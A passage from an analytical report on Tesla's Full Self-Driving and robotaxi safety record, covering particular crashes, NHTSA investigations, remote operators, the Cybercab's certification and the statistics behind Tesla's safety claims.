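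Tesla soon gave a different account. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving work, wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash (quoted in The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). A driver can press the accelerator without switching FSD off.

Data recovered from the car confirm that the driver had engaged FSD but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Shepardson observes that these findings support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash.

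The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, although The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* states that the agency blamed the driver and not FSD. The same article reports that the driver told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The pedal data cannot show whether he pressed the accelerator to the floor deliberately, because a man who passed out with his foot on it might leave much the same record. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy's *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self Driving*.

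The crash is therefore poor evidence that FSD drives badly, since FSD was not choosing the speed. It does raise the design question of whether a car with working cameras should accelerate when the driver fully presses the pedal on a short street that ends at a house. Tesla could have foreseen that drivers would sometimes press the accelerator by mistake or while unwell.

### What "Verified Engaged" establishes

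Less is known about the other fatal crashes. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, has been matching them to the reports Tesla files under the Standing General Order. Electrek says it compares the details Tesla leaves visible, such as the place, month, model and police force involved. The matches seem sound where only one fatal crash fits, as on Interstate 35 in Missouri, where a Model Y left the road and a woman died.

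One of these crashes happened in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. A Model Y ran off the left side of a highway, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and slid into an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. The police said that the Tesla's driver had lost control, and 6abc's *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026) repeated this without mentioning driver assistance. However, Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) found that Tesla's federal report marks the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

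The two accounts are compatible because a driver can switch the system off, grab the wheel or press the accelerator within the 30-second reporting window. The entry also does not specify whether the system was Autopilot or FSD. It is good evidence that one of them was on shortly before the crash, since Tesla is unlikely to have invented that, but not that the software steered the car off the road. The Katy crash would fit the same description, and the word "engaged" would not have revealed the use of the accelerator. Neither the police nor federal investigators appear to have published anything further on what the driver or the software did at Vineland.

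The table covers three more of these crashes. Its sources are Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) and two Electrek articles, *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*.

| Crash | What happened | What would settle the software's part |
|---|---|---|
| Buena Vista, New Jersey, July 2025 | A Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed the driver of another car | Which system was on |
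| Batavia, Illinois, March 2026 | A Model Y turning left hit a pickup; a passenger in the Tesla died | Whether the software or the driver made the turn |
| Clute, Texas, May 2026 | A Model 3 crashed at 104 mph, killing its driver | Whether the driver was pressing the accelerator |

The significance of the Buena Vista crash depends heavily on which system the driver was using. Autosteer alone does not stop for stop signs, so a driver using only Autosteer was relying on it somewhere it was never meant to work. If the driver was using FSD, the software failed at a task Tesla designed it to do. An override like the one at Katy could explain the speed at Clute, which is far above what Tesla's systems normally allow, but that is a guess.

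In another case, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped on Interstate 4 in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The highway patrol did not know why the car had stopped, and Electrek found that Tesla had marked its system as engaged. The car could have stopped in a traffic lane because of a software fault, or because the driver had stopped responding to the system's warnings. Tesla could probably determine which from its logs. It disclosed the pedal data from Katy within days, but withheld the details that would explain these crashes from its federal reports.

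### Whether the driver is an adequate safeguard

Tesla argues that FSD is a Level 2 system and that the driver is responsible for what the car does. NHTSA accepts this premise, writing in the opening summary of PE25012 that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. On this view, the driver is there to catch errors such as a missed red light.

An attentive driver can correct some faults in time. If FSD pulls away gently from a red light, a driver who is watching and takes 1.5 seconds to brake will stop the car after about ten feet, probably before it reaches the cross traffic. But many people look at their phones at red lights, and if the driver has just glanced down for two seconds, the car will travel about 50 feet and end up in the middle of the junction.

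In a hypothetical case, FSD steers across a double yellow line at 40 mph while another car approaches at the same speed, 250 feet away. The two cars will meet in about 2.1 seconds. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds has 0.6 seconds left to get back into the lane, and may well fail. NHTSA is concerned with this kind of fault when it asks whether FSD's sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". If Tesla's timelines include many such cases, stricter driver monitoring would not be an adequate remedy, because these drivers could have been watching the road the whole time.

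Poor visibility also makes the driver a less useful backup, because it can impair the driver and the cameras at the same time. Low sun dazzles both, and fog hides a stopped car from both. Tesla can rightly reply that a driver who notices fog should slow down without waiting for a warning. That argument is weaker when the driver can still see reasonably well and has no way of knowing that the cameras can't.

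Tesla also argues that it keeps improving the software, and it deserves credit for the repair at Joppa. But updates can make things worse. NHTSA noticed that Tesla often uses the term "regressions" in its internal documents and has asked what Tesla means by it. Software engineers normally use the word for something that worked in an earlier version and no longer does. A driver who has learned to trust FSD at a particular junction may not discover a regression until the car reaches that junction again.

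NHTSA has asked Tesla how much it expected each relevant update to reduce crashes, and how much each update did reduce them. Tesla may struggle to answer the second part because it has told the agency that it could not uniformly identify crashes that happened with FSD engaged.

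## Tesla's robotaxis and the Cybercab

Tesla's robotaxis run a version of the FSD software that is meant to drive without a supervising driver. The service opened in Austin on 22 June 2025, and seven months later a car carried riders without an employee on board for the first time.

### From a monitor in every car to none

The service began in a small mapped area of the city. A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car, and other vehicles followed behind, according to InsideEVs. Most of the first riders were invited investors, analysts and influencers, some of whom filmed the cars making mistakes. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one car that hesitated at a junction, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line. Another braked hard after passing parked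 police cars that were not in its way.

NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day and sent written questions on 1 July. Tesla answered in meetings and asked for confidentiality, so its answers are not public (Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025)).

ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* suggests that the system qualified for a higher level of automation because Tesla moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. The supervisor's seat affects safety but doesn't determine the level of automation. A supervisor in the passenger seat can't press the brake pedal and has to reach across for the wheel, and so is a weaker backup than one in the driver's seat.

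Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026. Musk had predicted before the launch that Tesla would probably have 1,000 robotaxis "within a few months", but the fleet grew slowly for almost a year and then very quickly.

| Date | Known vehicles | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About a dozen in Austin | Monitor in every car |
| 22 January 2026 | One car without a monitor | Monitors in the rest of the fleet |
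| Late February 2026 | Eight cars without a monitor | Monitors in other cars |
| 28 May 2026 | 42 registered in Texas | None in about 30 Austin cars and about six each in Dallas and Houston |
| 17 November 2026 | 1,507 registered in Texas, 773 of them Cybercabs | None in Austin or Dallas, as far as outsiders can tell |

The January to May figures for cars without monitors come from Robotaxi Tracker, a third-party service that InsideEVs cites. The registration figures come from the state, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) and IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

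Tesla's crash reports show that two of its cars in Austin had monitors in March, although news stories often date the end of monitors there to January. The Austin fleet seems to have been fully unsupervised only by August, when Bonk (2026) still reported it cautiously in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs by late November and that riders had spotted 518 of them. IT之家 notes that registered vehicles may not be carrying passengers yet. The number of robotaxis operating in Texas is therefore uncertain by several hundred. The state's register does not cover Florida.

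Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami as the other cities served in Texas and Florida. Tesla also runs cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers still supervise them because of California's rules.

### Seventeen crashes with a monitor on board

For most of the first year, Tesla marked every narrative in its federal crash reports as confidential, so outsiders could count its robotaxi crashes but not tell what had happened in them. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, still complained about the redactions in February. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* says that no other operator of automated driving systems had redacted all its narratives, and that Tesla had argued competitors could use the narratives to assess its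 progress.

Tesla refiled the reports without the redactions in May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces all 17 reports with their NHTSA report numbers. The table regroups them by what happened.

| What happened | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi | 8 | 0 to 6 mph | A monitor reported pain and sought a medical evaluation |
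| The software misjudged the space around the car | 5 | 1 to 18 mph | None |
| A remote operator drove the car into something | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | One minor injury |
| A dog ran into the road; a punctured tyre led to contact with a kerb | 2 | 27 and 17 mph | None |

In six of the first eight crashes, the robotaxi was stopped, usually at a red light or a stop sign, so it is hard to blame the software for those. The monitor who reported pain was in a car that stopped to yield, then crept forward at 2 mph before an SUV rear-ended it. Electrek raises the possibility that overcautious driving contributes to such crashes. It may, since a driver behind could think a creeping car is about to go, but that driver must still check that the road ahead is clear.

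The five misjudgements are better evidence about the software. The cars hit stationary objects: a metal chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, the bed of a parked tow truck, a wooden pole and the corner of a kerb. The cars that hit the pole and the kerb were reversing. Electrek suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors could have helped. This is a guess, but ultrasonic sensors are mainly used to measure short distances while parking.

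Tesla wrote the accounts, and they are brief. The company does not explain in any of them whether the cameras missed the object or the software detected it and misjudged the gap.

### Remote operators who drive

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the car instead of only advising it. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and would not continue, so the monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove straight into a barricade at a construction site.

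A third such crash happened in Houston after a Model Y stopped on a dead-end road. Walford (2026) writes in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that the remote operator steered the car onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek (2026) found that Tesla's report on the crash was the first of its 22 robotaxi reports to list a remote person as the driver.

By November the total had reached five, out of 43 robotaxi crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a persistent critic of Tesla who used NHTSA's data. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

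Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes, or about 12%. They must drive a far smaller share of the miles than that, which suggests that crashes are much more frequent per mile under remote control than under software control. The comparison is unfair to the operators in one respect, because they take over only where the software has already failed. They also rely on the car's cameras to see. None of the three crashes described above was serious, and the low speeds were probably a large part of the reason.

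Motorhead adds that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote person driving. This is because remote staff at Waymo and Zoox advise the vehicle and do not drive it. The newsletter also concedes that remote driving does not disqualify Tesla's system from Level 4. But Tesla marked its system as "verified engaged" in all five reports, even though a person was driving. As with the supervised FSD crashes, readers cannot tell from that label what was controlling the car at the moment of impact.

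### Crashes with no monitor, and Tesla's defence

Motorhead counts 24 crashes of cars without a monitor up to the end of September 2026: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The fleet was growing quickly, so the rise in August may not mean that the cars were driving worse. (Whether the crash rate rose depends on the mileage.)

Some of these crashes resemble the earlier ones. Walford describes two collisions in Austin with vehicles that were reversing, and one in Dallas where the car turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain. That was the second crash into a chain in about nine months. Tesla's software evidently still missed chains, although two crashes are too few to tell how often.

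The most serious injury in the 24 crashes probably came from a pothole. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over one at about 29 mph near a work zone in September, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care. NHTSA's form classes both this injury and the monitor's pain after the SUV hit the car as minor "with hospitalization", which makes both events sound worse than they were.

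Tesla defends its robotaxis by saying they have had very few serious crashes. In July its AI chief told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Cars without safety monitors had already been in several crashes by then, so the claim depends on what counts as notable.

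In October Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report. According to a machine-written summary by DoNews, a Chinese technology site, Tesla claimed about 3.1 million miles without an injury, an air bag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. If the summary is accurate, Tesla did not count the rider in Dallas as injured, perhaps because it had only the rider's account.

The usual reply is that monitors may have prevented the worst crashes. Averted crashes produce no crash reports, and Tesla does not appear to have published how often its monitors intervened. This is a strong objection to judging the software by the first seven months, when every car carried a monitor.

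That objection is weaker for the later record, because nobody in the car could have corrected the software's mistakes in the 24 crashes since May or on the many trips without a crash. The reported injuries were still minor, which is real evidence in Tesla's favour. But the record is too short to show much about deaths, since human drivers have so few fatal crashes that a few million miles of their driving would probably include none. Remote staff could also still take over when a car got stuck.

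### The school-zone petition

Crash reports omit dangerous driving that does not lead to a crash. On 23 September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review (DP26010) on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis and lists no crashes or injuries.

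The petitioner supplied links to three videos. To support the claim, a video would need to show both the car's speed and that the lower limit was in force at the time. The claim is still an allegation, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced by early December whether it will grant the petition.

The alleged kind of error is plausible. A school zone's limit typically applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so a car that followed only the street's ordinary limit would drive too fast when children were around. Tesla or NHTSA could easily test this.

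### Certifying a car without a brake pedal

The Cybercab raises a different problem, with the vehicle more than its driving. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and several federal safety standards are written for cars that have them. Tesla self-certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, on 3 September 2026, and estimated then that there were about 1,000 of the cars.

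NHTSA followed up a week later with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, highlights the brake standard, which reads: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The agency also asked about mirrors and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

Tesla has not made its reasoning public. NHTSA gave the company until 30 October to reply, and Tesla's public filing is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. But the agency's questions suggest two ways Tesla could have reached its conclusion.

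Tesla may have decided that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. Foot controls and mirrors are there for a driver to use, so requirements for them arguably have no purpose in a car that nobody can drive. The word "applicable" in the certification leaves room for this reading. The Cybercab would then still have to stop within the required distance, but it would not need a pedal to do so.

Alternatively, Tesla may have fitted temporary controls to certify the cars and then removed them. NHTSA asked about this, and its opening document describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached" controls. Rivers notes that this approach could conflict with rules against disabling required safety equipment.

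The argument about purpose is sensible as policy but weak as a reading of the brake standard, which makes no exception for cars without drivers. NHTSA is rewriting its standards on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, among others, and insists that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. The agency would have less need to rewrite them if manufacturers could already set them aside. Zoox's history also suggests that they cannot, since the company gave up on self-certification and obtained an exemption, in July 2026 according to Stan (2026), *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

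An exemption would cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year, too few for Tesla's plans. Texas registered 285 Cybercabs on one day in November, and Kothari reports that Musk eventually wants two million of them in the United States.

NHTSA does not appear to have published any finding by early December 2026. Without waiting for one, Tesla put the Cybercab on public sale in November at $29,990, with a compulsory subscription of $299 a month and deliveries planned for December (Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). If NHTSA decides that the car breaks a standard, Tesla would normally owe its owners a free remedy. It is hard to see what remedy would work for a car with no brake pedal, unless the new rules arrive first and NHTSA accepts that they resolve the violation.

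Whatever its result, the audit will not establish whether the software drives well. Still, the missing controls leave passengers no way to take over in an emergency, as Condon (2026) mentions in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*. A police officer or firefighter also cannot get in and drive the car out of the way, as they might with a Model Y.

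### Removing supervision at Cruise and at Tesla

Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, but Cruise had to persuade two California agencies before it could carry paying passengers without a driver. Tesla faced no comparable review in Texas. It removed its first monitor after seven months of rides with a small fleet, and it did not publish any internal evidence for that decision beforehand. By mid-February, it had reported 14 crashes in Austin (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026)).

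Tesla began cautiously, with one unsupervised car in January and eight a month later, so a hidden fault could have harmed few people. The later expansion is more worrying because the number of vehicles registered in Texas grew about 36-fold between late May and mid-November, and the same fault could now harm many more.

The two companies also differed in who could intervene once there were no monitors in the cars. Cruise had to send crews out to stuck cars. Tesla's remote staff can drive a stuck car away, which should mean fewer blocked streets but adds a new risk of crashes under remote control. Neither arrangement helps in an emergency that lasts a second or two, such as the one in San Francisco, unless the software stops the car and waits for help. Tesla does not appear to have disclosed whether its cars remain stopped after a collision that might involve a person.

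Tesla has been more secretive with the public than Cruise was in its ordinary reporting, but there is no evidence that it has hidden the worst part of a crash from regulators, as Cruise did with the dragging. Tesla kept its crash narratives from the public for months, but NHTSA had them and could act on them. From January to May 2026, riders in Austin could get into a car with no monitor without being able to read the descriptions of the fleet's earlier crashes, which were still redacted.

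## What crash rates can and cannot show

Outsiders can now read what happened in Tesla's early robotaxi crashes. To judge whether there were too many, they also need to know how far the cars drove and how often human drivers crash on similar streets.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, usually miles driven. Comparing two rates is fair only if both cover the same kind of crash, on similar roads, in cars of similar age, with similar drivers, and the mileage is known for both. Few published comparisons of automated and human driving meet all these conditions.

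Comparing crash rates based on different definitions of a crash can be badly misleading, because mild crashes far outnumber severe ones. NHTSA found that air bags deployed in 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. Counting only air-bag crashes in one fleet and all police-reported crashes in an identical fleet would make the first look more than five times safer.

The mix of roads has a smaller but still noticeable effect. Tesla estimates, as quoted in Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, that the average American driver has a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence for European regulators, highways made up 46% of the manual driving in its North American cars with active safety features in 2025, and 63% of the driving on FSD. If 46% of the average driver's miles were on highways, that driver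 would have a major collision every 724,000 miles. At 63%, it would be every 868,000 miles, a 20% improvement without any change in how safely the person drives.

### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

In 2023 about 1.26 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet had the same death rate, the expected number of deaths over *m* miles would be 1.26 × 10⁻⁸ × *m*, and the chance of seeing none would be *e* raised to minus that number. That chance falls to 5% when the expected number reaches 3.0. So a fleet has to drive 3.0 / (1.26 × 10⁻⁸), or about 238 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the national one. One death raises the requirement to about 377 million miles.

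Tesla's driverless robotaxis had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September 2026. Average human drivers would have had a 97.5% chance of driving that far without a death, so the distance is far too short to show that the robotaxis have a lower death rate. Cruise's five million miles were also far too few. Waymo's total of just over 200 million would be too few even if none of its cars had ever been in a fatal crash.

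Tesla's customers, by contrast, have driven far enough with FSD to support a meaningful comparison of death rates. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives a total of about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada. At the national rate, about 55 people would have died over that distance. But Koopman points out that Tesla does not publish a death rate for FSD. Tesla says the automatic reports from its cars do not record whether anyone died. Koopman replies that Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA anyway and could also count the lawsuits. He is right that Tesla could produce at least a rough figure.

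### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

Minor crashes are common enough that a small fleet can have a measurable crash rate within months. By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had been in 14 crashes, all with a safety monitor on board. Gioino puts the distance they had driven at about 800,000 miles. That is about one crash per 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) credits the estimate to Electrek.

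With only fourteen crashes, the measured rate could differ substantially from the true rate by chance. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

That range assumes the cars drove 800,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) explains that this figure is an extrapolation from roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. Electrek had earlier read a Tesla chart as showing about 500,000 miles by then. If "paid" excludes trips without a passenger, the cars drove more miles than any of these figures and crashed less often per mile.

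Gioino compares the result with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The article attributes this figure to Tesla drivers, but it is Tesla's estimate for American drivers in general. At that rate, a human would have three or four collisions in 800,000 miles, and the chance of having 14 or more would be well under one in 10,000.

Luck therefore does not explain the difference, but the comparison may still mislead because the two figures count different things. Tesla has to report almost any robotaxi crash that damages property, including contact at 1 or 2 mph. The "minor collisions" in its other figure appear to be harder impacts, in which the car's restraint controller nearly fired the air bags. Most of the Austin crashes happened at under 10 mph, and few of them seem likely to count as "minor collisions" in that sense.

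Another problem biases the comparison in the robotaxis' favour. The figure of 229,000 miles between minor collisions is an estimate. Tesla says it first estimated how often American vehicles have major collisions, then scaled that up using the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars. If the estimate for major collisions is too high, and there is good reason to think so, people drive farther than 229,000 miles between minor ones. The baseline also includes highways, which the early robotaxis did not use, and its drivers had no equivalent of the robotaxis' monitors, who may have prevented some crashes.

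Electrek's second baseline, one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, made the robotaxis' crash rate look about nine times that of human drivers. That baseline seems to count crashes, whereas the robotaxi figure counts vehicles in crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash roughly every 300,000 miles. This figure still leaves out crashes that are not reported to the police. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that these make up 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. If they are included, the average vehicle is in a crash very roughly every 140,000 miles.

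By that estimate, the robotaxis crashed about two and a half times as often as human drivers, and even this human baseline probably misses most collisions at walking speed. The early record is weak evidence that the supervised robotaxis did worse than human drivers, and it does not support any specific ratio between their crash rates.

### The count up to autumn 2026

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes up to the end of September. Over nearly two million driverless miles, that is one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of about 56,000 to 130,000. This range overlaps heavily with the one for the first 14 crashes, so the figures do not show that the cars became safer or more dangerous after the monitors left.

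Motorhead argues that the robotaxis' crashes grew faster than their mileage, but the available mileage figures suggest the opposite for the driverless cars. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results, relays that the driverless cars' total mileage grew about eightfold in the third quarter, so it must have been near 250,000 miles at the end of June. Six of the 24 crashes had happened by then, or one per 42,000 miles. The other 18 happened over roughly the next 1.75 million miles, or one per 97,000. Six crashes are too few to establish that safety improved, but there is no sign that it worsened.

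The Cybercab does not yet have a usable crash rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists four crashes of driverless Cybercabs in Austin and four of cars with a steering wheel, pedals and a person supervising. Combining the two groups would mix supervised and unsupervised driving, and Tesla has not published separate mileage for each.

Loynds also observes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is because a takeover that goes well produces no crash report. Estimating the risk of remote driving would require knowing how many takeovers there were in total.

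### Cruise's first million driverless miles

Cruise published a much more favorable comparison in 2023. It said that its cars, over their first million driverless miles, had been in 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and in 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. The human baseline came from a study by researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, working with Cruise. The study covered about 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in the city and included minor collisions that nobody had reported to the police. The resulting rate was about one crash per 15,400 miles.

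This design was good in some ways, because it compared the same kind of work in the same city and used a broad definition of a crash for both Cruise and human drivers. A 65% reduction implies about 23 Cruise collisions where human drivers would have had 65, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce.

Cruise's early driverless cars drove largely at night, on selected streets and at low speeds, while the ride-hail drivers they were compared with worked at all hours and went wherever passengers wanted. Cruise also took part in the study that set the benchmark for its cars. A million miles is too little driving to support strong conclusions about serious injuries.

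The study also gives reason to reconsider the criticism of Tesla's robotaxis. The table compares their early rate of one crash per 57,000 miles with four baseline crash rates for human drivers.

| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Tesla robotaxis' crash rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, whole country | 500,000 | Almost nine times as high |
| Tesla's estimate of minor collisions, whole country | 229,000 | Four times as high |
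| Electrek's estimate including unreported crashes | 200,000 | Three and a half times as high |
| All collisions of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | 15,400 | About a quarter as high |

The last row is no fairer than the others, since San Francisco is denser than Austin and the researchers had better ways of detecting minor collisions. Still, the 14 crashes behind the "nine times worse" figure would look like an excellent record against a different baseline.

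A collision rate mostly reflects common, mild crashes, so even a fair one would not have warned anyone about a failure as rare and severe as the pedestrian dragging. At the highest rate in Cruise's later estimate, one such event per 10 million miles, the first million miles would have had only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

### Tesla's claim that FSD is many times safer

Drive Tesla Canada reports 830 major collisions in the 4.4 billion miles driven with supervised FSD, or one per 5.3 million miles. With that many collisions, the margin of random error is only about 7% either way, but a large sample doesn't correct a biased comparison.

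Tesla's finance chief said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer than one driven by a person. The company changed its method that November and lowered the claim to seven times. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for a May 2026 Reuters investigation of both figures, and ten considered the result misleading marketing.

The largest error was comparing Tesla crashes in which air bags deployed with a federal estimate based on crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Many crashes that require a tow are not severe enough to set off an air bag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters using air-bag crashes for both figures. Tesla's calculated advantage fell from ten times to about three, and two other researchers checked his work.

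(Tesla's description suggests a further mismatch. It counts all the vehicles involved in those federal crashes, which would seem to include cars that drove away undamaged because only the other one needed a tow.)

Tesla says that, of the three federal sources it considered, the towed-vehicle data come closest to its own measure of a major collision. It notes that nearly 72% of the crashes in the main alternative involved only property damage. This is a fair reason to prefer the towed-vehicle data, but it does not explain why Tesla used all of the crashes in them when the data identify those with air-bag deployments.

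Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer than a person, because the comparison did not account for other differences. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so the threefold difference includes the effect of automatic emergency braking and other features that most new cars have. The earlier tenfold claim also included Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, where major collisions are rarer.

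Drivers and locations probably differ too. Koopman notes that Teslas built before 2014, which have no active safety features, went 776,000 miles between major collisions off the highway, about 50% farther than Tesla's national average of 505,000. These cars did better without FSD. Their owners may be more careful or live in safer places, or Tesla may be missing some of their crashes.

Koopman makes a weaker objection when he points to a large discrepancy between Tesla's figures for highway and other driving and NHTSA's figures for urban and rural roads. The two sets of figures need not agree, because Tesla's cover collisions and NHTSA's cover deaths, and because a rural road is often not a highway in Tesla's sense. His objection that Tesla's definition of a highway is vague is stronger. Tesla also estimated the national split between highway and other driving from the proportions for its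 own manually driven cars.

### Five seconds, thirty seconds and lost data

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised the shorter window in June 2026 in a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). They argue that dangerous driving by the software can force a driver to take over moments before a crash. (Much of the letter relies on Reuters and Koopman, so it is not independent evidence that Tesla's statistics are wrong.)

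Tesla uses a five-second window to allow for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. A short window has some merit, because a driver travelling at 70 mph who switches the system off 25 seconds before a crash drives almost half a mile without it, and the software may have had nothing to do with the crash. NHTSA uses its longer window to find crashes to examine, not to assign responsibility.

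Tesla's five-second window for counting crashes after Autopilot disengages is probably too short. In NHTSA's review of Autopilot, 43 of 55 crashes after an accidental steering override happened less than five seconds after the override. A five-second rule could therefore have missed up to 12 of the 55, more than a fifth. Tesla could easily publish its results for several windows so that readers can see how much the choice affects the crash rate.

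Missing data also reduce Tesla's crash count. A car can report its own crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. NHTSA says Tesla receives data mostly from crashes in which an air bag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a similar explosive device has fired. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because the car was so badly damaged.

The lost reports matter most when Tesla compares its cars with national figures, because federal researchers do not depend on a car's antenna to find a crash. They matter less when comparing Teslas on FSD with Teslas driven manually, because both groups lose some reports and the ratio of their crash rates changes only if one group loses a larger share.

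### Tesla's better evidence

Tesla says that the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison is between its own cars with and without FSD, and that the national average only reinforces the result. This comparison is Tesla's best reply to the critics because it removes the difference in crash definitions and most of the difference in vehicle age. It also produces much smaller numbers, as the table shows.

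| Comparison | FSD's apparent advantage | Main differences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Air-bag crashes on FSD or Autopilot against towed-vehicle crashes nationwide | 10 times | Crash definition, roads, vehicle age, drivers |
| The same, with air-bag crashes on both sides (Reuters) | About 3 times | Roads, vehicle age, drivers |
| FSD against manual driving in Teslas with active safety features, highways (Koopman) | 1.8 times | Type of highway, conditions, who uses FSD |
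| The same, for each of four types of road in 2025 (Tesla) | 1.7 to 3.2 times | Conditions, who uses FSD |

The last row comes from the file for European regulators, which makes a far more careful comparison than Tesla's public claims do. Cars on FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features on main roads that are not highways. They had 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. Splitting the results by road type keeps FSD from looking safer just because people use it more on highways.

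Tesla admits in the same file that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and it describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. The missing controls matter because drivers choose when to use FSD, and Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a fifth of the miles on one type of road are driven in hard conditions, such as heavy rain, and that cars crash five times as often in them. If drivers mostly take over in those conditions, so that only 5% of FSD's miles are hard, FSD's crash rate will be one-third lower even if it makes no difference to safety. If drivers never use FSD in those conditions, its rate will be 44% lower. With these numbers, drivers' choices could explain the whole gap on local streets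 but not the 69% gap on main roads.

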